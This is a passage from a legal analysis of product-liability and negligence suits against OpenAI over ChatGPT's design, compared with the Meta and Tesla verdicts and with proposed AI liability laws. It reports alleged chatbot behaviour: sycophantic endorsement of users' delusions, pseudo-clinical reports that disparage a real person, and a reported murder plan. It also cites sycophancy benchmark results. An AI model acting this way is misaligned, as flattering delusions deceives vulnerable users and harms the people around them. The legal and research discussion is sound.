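Plaintiffs also point to how ChatGPT used to work. In *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a Canadian businessman says ChatGPT was a useful tool for nearly two years and then changed without warning. The plaintiff's lawyers in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) cite a rule that OpenAI could have kept from its July 2022 guidelines, which told the model to reject a user's false premises. They allege that OpenAI had dropped the rule by the time it released GPT-4o.

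OpenAI could feasibly have restored the rule, but the model might not have followed it. OpenAI released GPT-4 while the 2022 guidelines were in force, and Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues found that it was among the assistants that were sycophantic. An older model would also have been worse at many other tasks, which counts as a disadvantage for users. The fairest comparison is with a model that has GPT-4o's abilities and differs only in its training on agreement.

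Although OpenAI could not have put Claude inside ChatGPT, a rival's model can still be useful evidence, as the Ford Mustang was in *Soule*. If Claude challenged delusions more often at a similar price, that suggests other developers already knew how to make a model do this. OpenAI can respond that the two companies had different data and that Claude may have been worse in other ways. It cannot make that response about o3, which it owned and was already selling.

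### What the comparison tests found

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations in which the user became increasingly delusional over 12 messages. The models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the places that called for one, and did worse when the user hinted at a dangerous plan instead of stating it. Claude Sonnet 4 performed best. *Spiral-Bench* (2025), by the developer Sam Paech, used one model to play a suggestible user for 20 turns and another to grade the replies. GPT-5 and o3 both scored about 87 out of 100, GPT-4o scored far lower, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored about 22.

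The o3 result may be the most useful of these for the Soelberg estates, because OpenAI released o3 more than three months before the deaths.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in a test designed to provoke them. But in its October 2025 tests on psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the updated version. A model can therefore flatter users less in general and still respond badly to delusions. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, a much smaller improvement than in the automated scores.

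In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same escalating delusional history at three lengths and had people rate the replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were high-risk and tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were much safer, and they intervened more strongly when the history was longer. Longer conversations therefore do not inevitably make a model's replies less safe. But both safer models came out months after Soelberg died, so they show what later training achieved, not what OpenAI could have sold him.

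Delusion tests are much better at predicting what a model will write than whether someone will be hurt. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, an average of more than 20,000 messages a person. Most simulations use a dozen or so. No published study shows that models that score better on these tests cause fewer psychiatric crises or violent acts.

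Experiments with people offer some support for a causal link. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had participants discuss personal conflicts with sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbots. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbots became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The participants were not psychotic, and the study measured intentions, not violence. It still shows that changing how much a model agrees with people can change how they think about someone else in their lives.

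### "No one can point to the line of code"

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) repeats the objection, from the discussion of *Garcia*, that language models are too opaque for a plaintiff to say which part should have been different.

Plaintiffs can define the alternative design by how the company trains the model and how the result behaves, even though no engineer wrote a line of code telling ChatGPT that a printer was spying on Soelberg. For example, an expert could propose GPT-4o trained with less weight on user ratings and with thousands of examples of calm disagreement with delusional users. The expert would report how often each version endorsed a delusion, how often it wrongly doubted a true story, and how well it did on ordinary tasks. OpenAI used this approach itself in April 2025, when it identified a behavior it didn't want, blamed a change in training,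 and replaced the model without finding a faulty line of code.

An expert can apply the same approach to real conversations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed part of Brooks's chats with classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had published in March 2025. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's replies showed unwavering agreement. This suggests OpenAI could have measured the problem in the months before Soelberg died.

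What would have happened in a single conversation remains unproved. Suppose Soelberg made 500 delusional claims and the safer model would have endorsed only 5% of them. That would be a large improvement, but the model would still have endorsed 25 claims, and he might have remembered only those.

The result also depends on when the safer model enters the conversation. Brooks believed he had made a major mathematical discovery. When *New York Times* reporters had Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash take over his ChatGPT conversation at different points, both continued much as ChatGPT had. But when Brooks described the discovery to Gemini in a new chat, Gemini told him it was almost certainly not real, which helped break the delusion. Anthropic found a similar problem in December 2025. When it placed its newest models in conversations where earlier versions had already been sycophantic, they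 corrected course only 10% to 37% of the time. An expert should therefore test the safer model from the first message, even though a simulated user then has to supply Soelberg's side of the conversation.

Statistics can sometimes fill this gap. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law required plaintiffs to show that a drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. By that reasoning, if ten in a million vulnerable users of GPT-4o hurt someone and only four would have done so with the alternative, six of the ten injuries were avoidable, so any given injury was probably avoidable. If seven would still have hurt someone with the alternative, the claim fails. Nobody has published rates like these for chatbots, so the estates will probably have to rely on psychiatrists and the details of Soelberg's chats.

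### The cost of disagreement

A less agreeable model will sometimes doubt people who are telling the truth. Jane Doe, for example, says an ex-boyfriend stalked her, sent reports about her to her family and impersonated her company email address. A model trained to treat fears of being watched as a symptom might have told her to see a psychiatrist. Whistleblowers and victims of domestic abuse could get the same response.

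The safest alternative is a model that offers ordinary explanations and helps the user check them, without diagnosing anyone or stating as fact claims it can't verify. If a user mentioned a blinking printer, the model could explain what the light usually means and how to see which devices are on the network. That would help a person who really was under surveillance about as much as one who was not.

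OpenAI can also argue that many people liked GPT-4o's warmth, and the protests when OpenAI withdrew it support this. But user satisfaction is a poor measure of benefit here, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic replies as better. Under *Barker*, OpenAI would have to persuade a California jury that the benefit of the extra agreement outweighed the danger. That would be difficult because OpenAI has said that GPT-5 became less sycophantic while improving in other ways.

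### Doe v. OpenAI: harm to someone who never opened the chat

Jane Doe sued OpenAI on April 9, 2026. She alleges that GPT-4o convinced her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. When she urged him to get help, he replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity". He also wrote that it used to disagree with him about his health but had come to agree after thousands of hours of input. If his account is accurate, a test of only the model's first answer would have missed the defect.

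He then allegedly used ChatGPT to produce dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. One report gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. Doe proposes that ChatGPT decline to write characterizations of real, named people. As worded, that would also block biographies, job references and advice about a difficult boss. A ban on clinical scores and diagnoses of private individuals would be easier to defend. OpenAI's usage policies already prohibited evaluating people by their social behavior or personal traits, so the company would struggle to argue that enforcing that rule would deprive users of anything valuable.

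The suit also concerns how OpenAI handled the man's account. On August 28, 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and the company deactivated it. OpenAI rejected his appeal that day but restored the account the next day, saying it had made a mistake. Doe reported him in November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, never followed up. He threatened her over the following weeks, and in January 2026 police arrested him over bomb threats and an alleged assault.

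After a criminal court ordered the man's release in April, Doe asked for an emergency order. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI on April 13 to keep the account blocked until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by April 17. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation, which is hard to reconcile with Doe's November report. The order was temporary and was not a finding that OpenAI had a duty to Doe or that ChatGPT was defective. The logs may matter more in the long run, because Doe based her complaint mostly on what the man sent her.

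### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, Phoenix Ikner, a student at Florida State University, allegedly shot and killed two people on campus and wounded several others. The widow of Tiru Chabba, who was one of those killed, filed *Vandana Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) in federal court in Florida. She alleges that over several months Ikner talked to ChatGPT about loneliness, depression, suicide and earlier school shootings, uploaded photographs of guns, and asked when the student union was busiest. On the day of the attack, he allegedly asked what would happen if there were a shooting at the university.

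Her claim is partly about sycophancy, since she says ChatGPT flattered Ikner and accepted his view of the world. But her most important proposal is a system that connects warning signs across conversations and sends dangerous ones to a human reviewer. Many of the individual questions have innocent explanations, because students ask when the union is busy, hunters ask about guns, and journalists ask about past shootings. By contrast, Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit in which ChatGPT allegedly gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband. In that case, a model that reliably refused such requests would have been enough.

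Detecting the pattern would be hard because attackers are rare. Suppose 80 of 800 million users are planning a shooting in a given week. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the others would flag 72 attackers and about 80,000 other people. At ten minutes a case, about 333 full-time reviewers could check them all. OpenAI could afford that, so human review could be a reasonable alternative design even though automatic calls to the police would not be. But the one-in-10,000 error rate is a guess, and Joshi would need an expert to show that a rate close to that was possible in April 2025.

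OpenAI denies wrongdoing (Fortune, 2026). It argues that it could not have known Ikner's plans and has also raised a free speech defense, which Joshi disputes (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Under *Aubin*, she does not have to prove an alternative design, but a specific one would help her answer the argument that nobody could have recognized the danger. Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed a separate suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). The Florida Attorney General's Office has also sued OpenAI, and it opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors read the chats.

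### Suspending an account: design or duty?

Some parts of account suspension are design choices. OpenAI decides which risks its classifiers look for, what score locks an account, and whether a reviewer can see earlier flags. These choices affect every user, and an expert can compare them with alternatives. In *Doe*, however, the automated system flagged the account and OpenAI locked it, but a person allegedly then decided to unlock it. A mistaken decision about one customer is not a defect shared by every copy of ChatGPT, so Doe pleads negligence as well as strict liability.

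Negligence requires a duty, and people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crimes. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court explained that a defendant who did not help create the danger usually has such a duty only if it has a special relationship with the victim or the attacker. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the same court found such a relationship between a therapist and a patient who had threatened to kill a particular woman. OpenAI will argue that it is not a therapist. Doe can reply that OpenAI knew who the target was, because she told it, and that it could easily lock the account.

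The plaintiff has a better argument if ChatGPT made Soelberg more dangerous, because OpenAI would be responsible for its product's contribution and not only for failing to stop him. The design claim therefore supports the duty claim. If the logs show that he was already delusional and used ChatGPT only to write down his own ideas, both claims are weaker.

Doe's first claim is negligent entrustment, the rule that can make someone liable for lending a car to a driver they know is drunk. Joshi makes a similar claim, which National Law Review calls novel. The comparison to lending a car fits Doe's case fairly well after her November report, since OpenAI kept supplying the product and could withdraw it at any time. It is weaker for Joshi unless she can prove that OpenAI itself knew about Ikner's chats before the shooting, not just that its software could have noticed the danger.

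Even in *Doe*, the August flag may be weaker evidence than it appears. The flag was for weapons, but the man was obsessed with breathing, sleep apnea and his ex-girlfriend. A reviewer who looked only for weapons could have correctly dismissed the flag as a false positive and still missed a stalker. A better design would have had the reviewer assess the whole account and would have linked Doe's report to the earlier flag.

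Suspension also has limits. The man could have written to Doe without ChatGPT, and most of the threats she describes were voicemails and texts. A banned user can also come back. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the February 2026 school shooting in Canada, and after the attack it found that the shooter had opened a second one. A plaintiff who proposes suspension should therefore propose a way to detect new accounts, such as matching payment details or phone numbers, and count the loss of privacy as a disadvantage.

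## K.G.M. v. Meta: how a jury judged software design

No jury has yet decided whether a chatbot needed a safer design, but two have decided similar questions about other software. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed or operated Instagram and YouTube. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a death involving its driver-assistance software. Neither jury had to find a reasonable alternative design, but the plaintiffs in both cases pointed to safer versions the companies could have built.

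### The features on trial

K.G.M., whom news reports call Kaley, is a 20-year-old Californian who said she became addicted to both apps as a child. Her case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. Bansal counts more than 3,000 suits in the same California coordinated proceeding (*Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, 2026). Snap and TikTok settled with K.G.M. shortly before trial.

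The disputed features included endless scroll, autoplay, likes and comments, beauty filters and push notifications, according to MLex. K.G.M. testified that notifications gave her a "rush" and that she went to the bathroom at school to check them. She also said her attempts to limit her use had failed, Fortune (2026) reported.

Her lawyers had also pleaded product liability, but Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed those claims because she considered the platforms services, not products. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* quotes her comparison to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". She thought the two design-defect tests did not suit something everyone uses differently, and that negligence was more adaptable. In *Neville v. Snap*, a suit over fentanyl that minors bought through Snapchat, another California judge called the choice between product and service a "false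 dichotomy" and let product claims proceed. The judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases could follow either approach.

### What the jury decided

Jurors answered seven questions about Meta on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). Two were about whether Meta was negligent in "the design or operation of Instagram" and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five were about warnings, and none of the seven mentioned an alternative design. A plaintiff in a negligence case can use a safer design to help show what a reasonable company would have done, but does not have to prove one as a separate element.

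The verdict form also didn't require jurors to identify which feature was at fault. Before trial, Meta had asked for separate rulings on 20 injuries, features and warnings. Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court refused on November 5, 2025, because California procedure allows such a ruling only if it disposes of an entire claim. The jury could therefore consider the features together, and the verdict doesn't show whether autoplay or beauty filters alone would have been enough for liability. A plaintiff in Texas could not leave that question open, because Texas law requires proof of a specific safer alternative.

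The court instructed jurors not to hold a company liable for showing other people's content or for "recommending" it, according to instructions quoted in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026). The jury had to base its verdict on the remaining features.

The jury found against both companies on March 25 and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's 70% share came to $4.2 million and Google's to $1.8 million. The *Verdict Form* for damages records that jurors also found clear and convincing evidence that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which California requires for punitive damages.

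### Evidence that the companies could have changed

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, gave some of the most specific testimony about feasible changes. He told the jury that Instagram had added a notice telling users they were "all caught up" on the past 48 hours of posts, then dropped it. He also said that turning off or restricting features for children could have made a huge difference. *Meta Knew About Addiction Issues and Misled Parents, Whistleblowers Testify in Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyers responded that he had averaged only three hours a week after returning to Instagram as a consultant, and knew little about its later safety work.

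Instagram had already shipped the notice, which is strong evidence that it was feasible. K.G.M. might have ignored it, though, so it is weaker evidence that she would have stopped scrolling. Another former executive, Brian Boland, testified that Meta could predict users' ages from their behavior. If so, Meta could have restricted features for many children who had lied about their age without restricting them for adults.

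The plaintiff's marketing expert cited research estimating one year's revenue from advertising to under-17s at almost $5 billion for Instagram and over $2 billion for YouTube. Meta objected that none of the researchers had experience modeling ad revenue, MLex reported. Even if the estimates are right, they don't measure the cost of a safer design. Turning off autoplay for teenagers would have lost the companies only part of that revenue, and a company's lost revenue is different from what users lose.

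An internal TikTok test came closer to measuring what users lose. Christakis (2026), in an expert report for plaintiffs in the wider litigation, says the test made a non-personalized feed the default. About 32% of users turned the new setting off within a week. Viewing time, likes, comments and shares per video fell, while the number of sessions rose. TikTok's researchers concluded that engaging users required personalization. Christakis points out that about two-thirds of users kept the new default.

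The data don't fully support either reading. People often leave a default alone because they haven't noticed it or can't be bothered to change it, so keeping the setting doesn't prove they liked it. Lower viewing time doesn't prove they were worse off, because the alternative was meant to reduce compulsive viewing. But the test shows that TikTok could build the feed, and it gives a jury a rough measure of how many people disliked it enough to switch back.

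Christakis also describes a proposal by Instagram engineers to estimate how likely each image was to make teenagers compare their appearance with someone else's, and to show the riskiest images less often. An engineer testified that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, did not approve it. This is good evidence that Meta considered and rejected a safeguard. But because the safeguard depends on what each image shows, it would have been hard to argue for before K.G.M.'s jury, which could not hold Meta liable for recommending content.

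Instagram's later Teen Accounts, which apply stricter default settings to teenagers, also suggest that such changes were feasible. *What Teen Accounts Show About Platform Design and Liability*, in the Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property, argues that the accounts show a platform can adopt safer settings without losing its core functions. But K.G.M. would have had trouble using them to prove negligence, because *Ault* allows evidence of later fixes to prove strict liability, not negligence. She would have needed to offer them for another purpose, such as rebutting a claim that the changes were impossible.

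### The defense on causation

The companies argued that other parts of K.G.M.'s life explained her depression and anxiety. They blamed the harsh social dynamics of her high school, and court documents said she had witnessed domestic violence at home when she was four, MLex reported. OpenAI has similarly argued that Adam Raine was suicidal before he used ChatGPT. But a negligent company is liable if its conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if it was not the only cause, according to an attorney analysis published by Thomson Reuters (2026).

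K.G.M. relied on her own testimony and on a psychiatrist, Dr. Bagot, who concluded that features such as autoplay could cause harms like hers. No experiment could show how K.G.M. herself would have grown up with a different Instagram. Judge Kuhl agreed with Google that the causation issues were "undeniably complex" but left them to the jury.

Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) objects that features such as endless scroll and autoplay can't hurt anyone without content. It argues that they would addict nobody if every Instagram post were a video of paint drying. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, similarly told Scientific American that separating content from decisions about how to deliver it is "illusory".

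The thought experiment shows that the harm requires content, but design may still contribute to it. A cigarette lighter can't burn down a house without something flammable, yet its maker may still be liable for leaving out a child-resistant mechanism. The reasonable alternative design test keeps the posts the same and changes the feature. If, to use invented numbers, K.G.M. would have spent two hours a day on those posts in a feed that ended, instead of six in one that didn't, the design made a difference. Judge Kuhl used similar reasoning in her pretrial ruling, holding that a company can be liable for a feature that draws a user into harmful viewing even if the user would not have been hurt without the content.

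### Appeals and settlements

On June 9, 2026, Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's features harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). She again rejected defenses based on Section 230 and the First Amendment. According to the plaintiff's lawyers, she also upheld the punitive damages, finding that Meta had willfully and consciously disregarded minors' safety (Social Media Victims Law Center, *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict*, 2026).

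Meta is appealing, and Google said it would. An appeals court could reverse the verdict on Section 230 grounds without deciding whether a jury may judge software design. But in April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 did not block the state's claims about Instagram's features, the law firm Crowell & Moring reported. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March, but Roll Call notes that the case concerned deceiving consumers, so it offers little guidance on alternative designs.

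The next Los Angeles test case was due for trial in July, but the plaintiff, a Florida teenager, settled with TikTok, YouTube and Snap and then dropped her claims against Meta. Jury selection for a second trial began on October 28, with Meta and Snap as the remaining defendants. The plaintiffs, 18-year-old K.D.B. from Mississippi and 16-year-old S.J. from Illinois, complained about features including endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, which count how many days in a row two users have exchanged messages, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction claims*.

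That trial ended before opening statements. Meta settled with K.D.B. on October 30, during jury selection, as *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reported. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap settled with both plaintiffs the following Monday. The terms are confidential. Goldman told Bansal that when test cases settle, the parties don't get the information the trials were supposed to provide. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thought the companies had decent defenses on causation but feared a massive verdict.

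The $6 million award is therefore the only amount a jury has set in the Los Angeles cases. Meta has agreed to pay far more elsewhere, including up to $17.1 billion in an August settlement with 52 attorneys general. Neither the settlements nor their amounts establish that any feature was defective.

### A feature-by-feature method

A separate group of more than 3,000 federal social media cases is before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Northern California. In November 2023 she examined each alleged defect in two stages, rather than deciding whether a whole platform was a product.

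The judge first considered whether the company could fix each defect without changing what it published. Better parental controls, age checks and tools that let users limit their own time passed this test, because a company can add them and leave every post in place. She reasoned that fixing endless feeds, or adding default session limits and nighttime blocks, would require the platforms to publish less of other people's content, so Section 230 barred the design claims over those features.

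She then considered whether each feature that passed was enough like a tangible product. Parental controls are easy to compare with the locks on physical goods. In *USA Trends and Developments*, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) say this approach helps plaintiffs because they don't have to show that software in general is a product.

Judge Kuhl let a jury consider endless scroll but no product liability claims, while Judge Gonzalez Rogers, in federal court, allowed product liability claims but not over endless feeds. The federal method is more useful for the reasonable alternative design test because it requires a specific change for each complaint. However, a judge who examines each feature alone could miss their combined effect. Béjar testified, for example, that notifications bring users back to a feed that then keeps them scrolling.

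### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, can steer and control speed but needs an attentive driver. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

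The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let drivers use it on other roads, and that it did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. These criticisms suggest two alternative designs, one that turns Autopilot off outside the roads it was made for and one that monitors the driver more closely.

Both designs were feasible before 2019. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates crashes, recommended such safeguards to Tesla and other carmakers in 2017. That year General Motors introduced Super Cruise, which worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check whether the driver was watching the road.

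Causation was harder to prove. Tesla said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Turning Autopilot off would not have stopped him from dropping his phone. The plaintiffs answered that he took his eyes off the road because he trusted the software.

The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility, which came to about $43 million in compensation, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge let the verdict stand, and Tesla appealed. According to 快科技 (2026), a Chinese technology outlet citing Electrek, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court on July 9, 2026 to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut Tesla's punitive damages to about $129 million. The states argued that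 excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

The verdict is encouraging for the estate of Suzanne Adams, who may never have used ChatGPT. Benavides and Angulo weren't using Autopilot, and the jury still held Tesla liable even though the driver bore more of the responsibility. The verdict is less useful as a precedent on alternative designs because Florida law did not require the plaintiffs to prove one.

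### What carries over to chatbots

Internal tests are as useful to plaintiffs against a chatbot company as against TikTok. Chatbot companies also test changes on some users and compare the results, so plaintiffs should request the records of every safeguard test, including tests of safeguards that managers rejected. The best records would show how much harm a safeguard prevented and how much less useful it made the chatbot. A company that measured only time spent or user ratings would have little evidence that a safeguard made its product worse for users.

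A plaintiff could also cite a rival's features as an alternative design, such as Super Cruise in a case against Tesla, or a competitor's better model or crisis alert in a case against OpenAI. The idea of restricting software to the conditions it was built for could apply to chatbots too. If a company tested its model's refusals mainly in short conversations, a plaintiff can argue that it should have added stronger safeguards before letting users continue for hundreds of messages. However, a car can use a map to tell whether it is on a highway. Only message counts and session times are as easy for a chatbot company to check, and it needs a classifier to guess whether a conversation has become dangerous.

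Chatbot plaintiffs may also have better evidence of causation than K.G.M. did. She had to connect years of scrolling with her depression and anxiety. The Raines and Shamblins have transcripts of what ChatGPT wrote in the hours before their sons died, though they still have to show that a different reply would have changed what happened.

Section 230 helps a chatbot company less than a social media company because a chatbot writes its own replies instead of ranking other people's posts. Judge Gonzalez Rogers's objection to session limits is also weaker for chatbots, because a cap would restrict the company's own output. The company could still raise a First Amendment defense.

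But separating the alternative design from content is harder with a chatbot. Instagram could end its feed after 50 posts without changing any of the posts. A model trained to refuse Adam Raine's questions, or to challenge Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions, would have written different replies. K.G.M.'s lawyers could win without relying on third-party content, which jurors had to disregard, but the Raines' main argument depends on what ChatGPT wrote.

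The *K.G.M.* approach works best for crisis alerts, parental controls, memory settings and time limits, which can operate without changing the model's answers. For refusals and sycophancy, plaintiffs still face the question *Garcia* left open, which is when a chatbot's words count as design. Neither *K.G.M.* nor *Benavides* required a court to decide it.

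## The AI LEAD Act, California's SB 243 and the EU directive: legislatures set the test

The juries in *K.G.M.* and *Benavides* applied general rules of negligence and product liability to software. Legislatures can write more specific rules, and their approaches differ. A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would require people who challenge an AI system's design to prove that a safer alternative existed. California lists safeguards that certain chatbots must have. The European Union has extended its product liability law to software without requiring anyone to propose an alternative design.

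### Congress: the AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* in September 2025. They argue in the bill that AI companies often put speed to market ahead of safety. The bill would let injured people, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general sue developers in federal court.

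The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) defines the product it covers as "an artificial intelligence system", so a developer could not defeat a federal claim by calling its chatbot a service. The bill's findings also say it sets rules "without implicating expressive speech". That finding would not bind a court, because Congress can't settle a First Amendment question through legislative findings.

For design claims, the bill copies the Restatement's section 2(b) almost word for word, so the claimant must prove a reasonable alternative design. The relevant date is the time of "sale or distribution", which may help with the dating problem, since a company arguably distributes a chatbot every day the chatbot is online.

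Under the bill, the claimant does not have to prove an alternative design if the product's design is "manifestly unreasonable", the exception that the appeal court mentioned in *Aubin*. Few general-purpose chatbots would fall within this exception, as with the Restatement's.

A claimant could also ask the court to infer a defect from the circumstances, without identifying a specific fault. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it must not have resulted solely from other causes. If a chatbot helping with algebra suddenly told a child to hurt herself, the inference would be reasonable, because that hardly ever happens unless something is wrong with the product. Adam Raine's parents would have a harder time, because suicides have many causes. They would do better to define the incident as ChatGPT's dangerous answers rather than his suicide. His earlier depression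 would rule out the inference only if it was the sole cause.

The AI LEAD Act ties the alternative-design requirement to its negligence claim and doesn't repeat it in the separate strict liability claim. A plaintiff could therefore plead strict liability and argue that no alternative is necessary. If that reading is right, the requirement would be easy to avoid. The company would answer that the requirement covers anyone who calls a design "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase the strict liability claim uses.

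Other provisions clearly favor plaintiffs. Developers could not use their terms and conditions to waive users' rights, dictate where users can sue or unreasonably limit liability. That would undercut the arbitration clause and $100 liability cap that Zane Shamblin's parents are fighting. The act would apply to any suit filed after it passed, even if the harm came earlier.

The AI LEAD Act would also leave stronger state protections in place. Its alternative-design requirement applies only to suits under the act, so a California family could still sue under state law and make the company justify its design. That probably explains why Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which both represent families in these cases, endorsed a bill with a requirement their California clients don't currently face.

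The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and public reports show no vote on it. It will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

### Illinois: training as an alternative design

In February 2026, Illinois senators introduced SB 3502, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, and SB 3590, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (both Illinois General Assembly, 2026), with the same operative wording. Both would require the plaintiff to prove a "technologically feasible and practical alternative design" that would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk. The alternative could not significantly impair the product's usefulness to its "intended and legitimate users".

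This is close to the Texas test, but the Illinois bills adapt it to AI. The alternative can be a different method of development, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and testing. The definition of design also covers "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in a product". Under these provisions, a plaintiff would not have to identify a faulty line of code. Soelberg's estate could propose a model trained with less weight on user approval, and OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that no engineer had designed the model to endorse delusions.

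In other ways the bills are harder on plaintiffs than the AI LEAD Act. They contain no exception for manifestly unreasonable designs and no provision for inferring a defect from the circumstances. They would also create a rebuttable presumption that a product is not defective if the company had documented its testing in line with industry best practice, reduced foreseeable risks, disclosed them, and met several other conditions.

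The bills also contain apparent mistakes. They join the claims for careless design, poor warnings and broken warranties with "and", which, read literally, would make a plaintiff prove all three. Another clause would require the plaintiff to prove that the developer did account for foreseeable unintended uses, though the drafters presumably meant that it did not.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3502* (2026) and *Bill Status for SB 3590* (2026) show that both bills went to a Senate subcommittee on AI and social media on February 18. SB 3502 had gained co-sponsors by mid-April but had no recorded votes, according to FastDemocracy's *AI Product Liability Act* (2026). Lawmakers adjourned on June 1. Szalinski, Hytrek and Schweikert's *Glock Ban, Prescription Drug Board Among Measures That Stall in Final Days* (2026) reported that stalled measures could return in the fall session.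 No later report shows either bill advancing.

### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. ChatGPT arguably fits, since it remembers users and talks to them about their feelings. The exclusion for customer service and technical tools applies only to bots that people use solely for those purposes.

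California's SB 243 bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish its details. The law does not specify how well the protocol has to work. A company whose model refused to produce such content at the first message but produced it at the three-hundredth could still say it had maintained a protocol throughout.

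When an operator knows that a user is a minor, California's SB 243 requires it to disclose that the chatbot is AI, take reasonable steps against sexually explicit material, and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Even if Adam's nearly four hours a day in March 2025 had been continuous, the law would have guaranteed him only one reminder a day, and the evidence that such reminders reduce use is weak. These duties also do not apply if a child gives a false birthday and the company believes it.

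Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If a court counted each missed referral as a separate violation, 50 of them would bring at least $50,000 in damages. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Those figures would show how often the safeguard triggers, but not how many of the users were at risk.

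### What a legal requirement proves about design

Once a state requires a safeguard and companies supply it, a company can no longer plausibly say the safeguard is impossible. But a requirement is much better evidence for the period after it takes effect. Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin and Suzanne Adams died before SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Mathias Habib's crisis came afterward, but he lived in Lebanon, and SB 243 defines an operator as someone who makes a chatbot available "to a user in the state", so his family may be unable to sue under the statute. They could still use it to show that OpenAI had to have crisis referrals ready for Californians at the time.

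Breaking the law can also help prove negligence. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if four conditions hold:

1. The defendant violated a statute.
2. The violation caused the injury.
3. The injury was of a kind the statute was meant to prevent.
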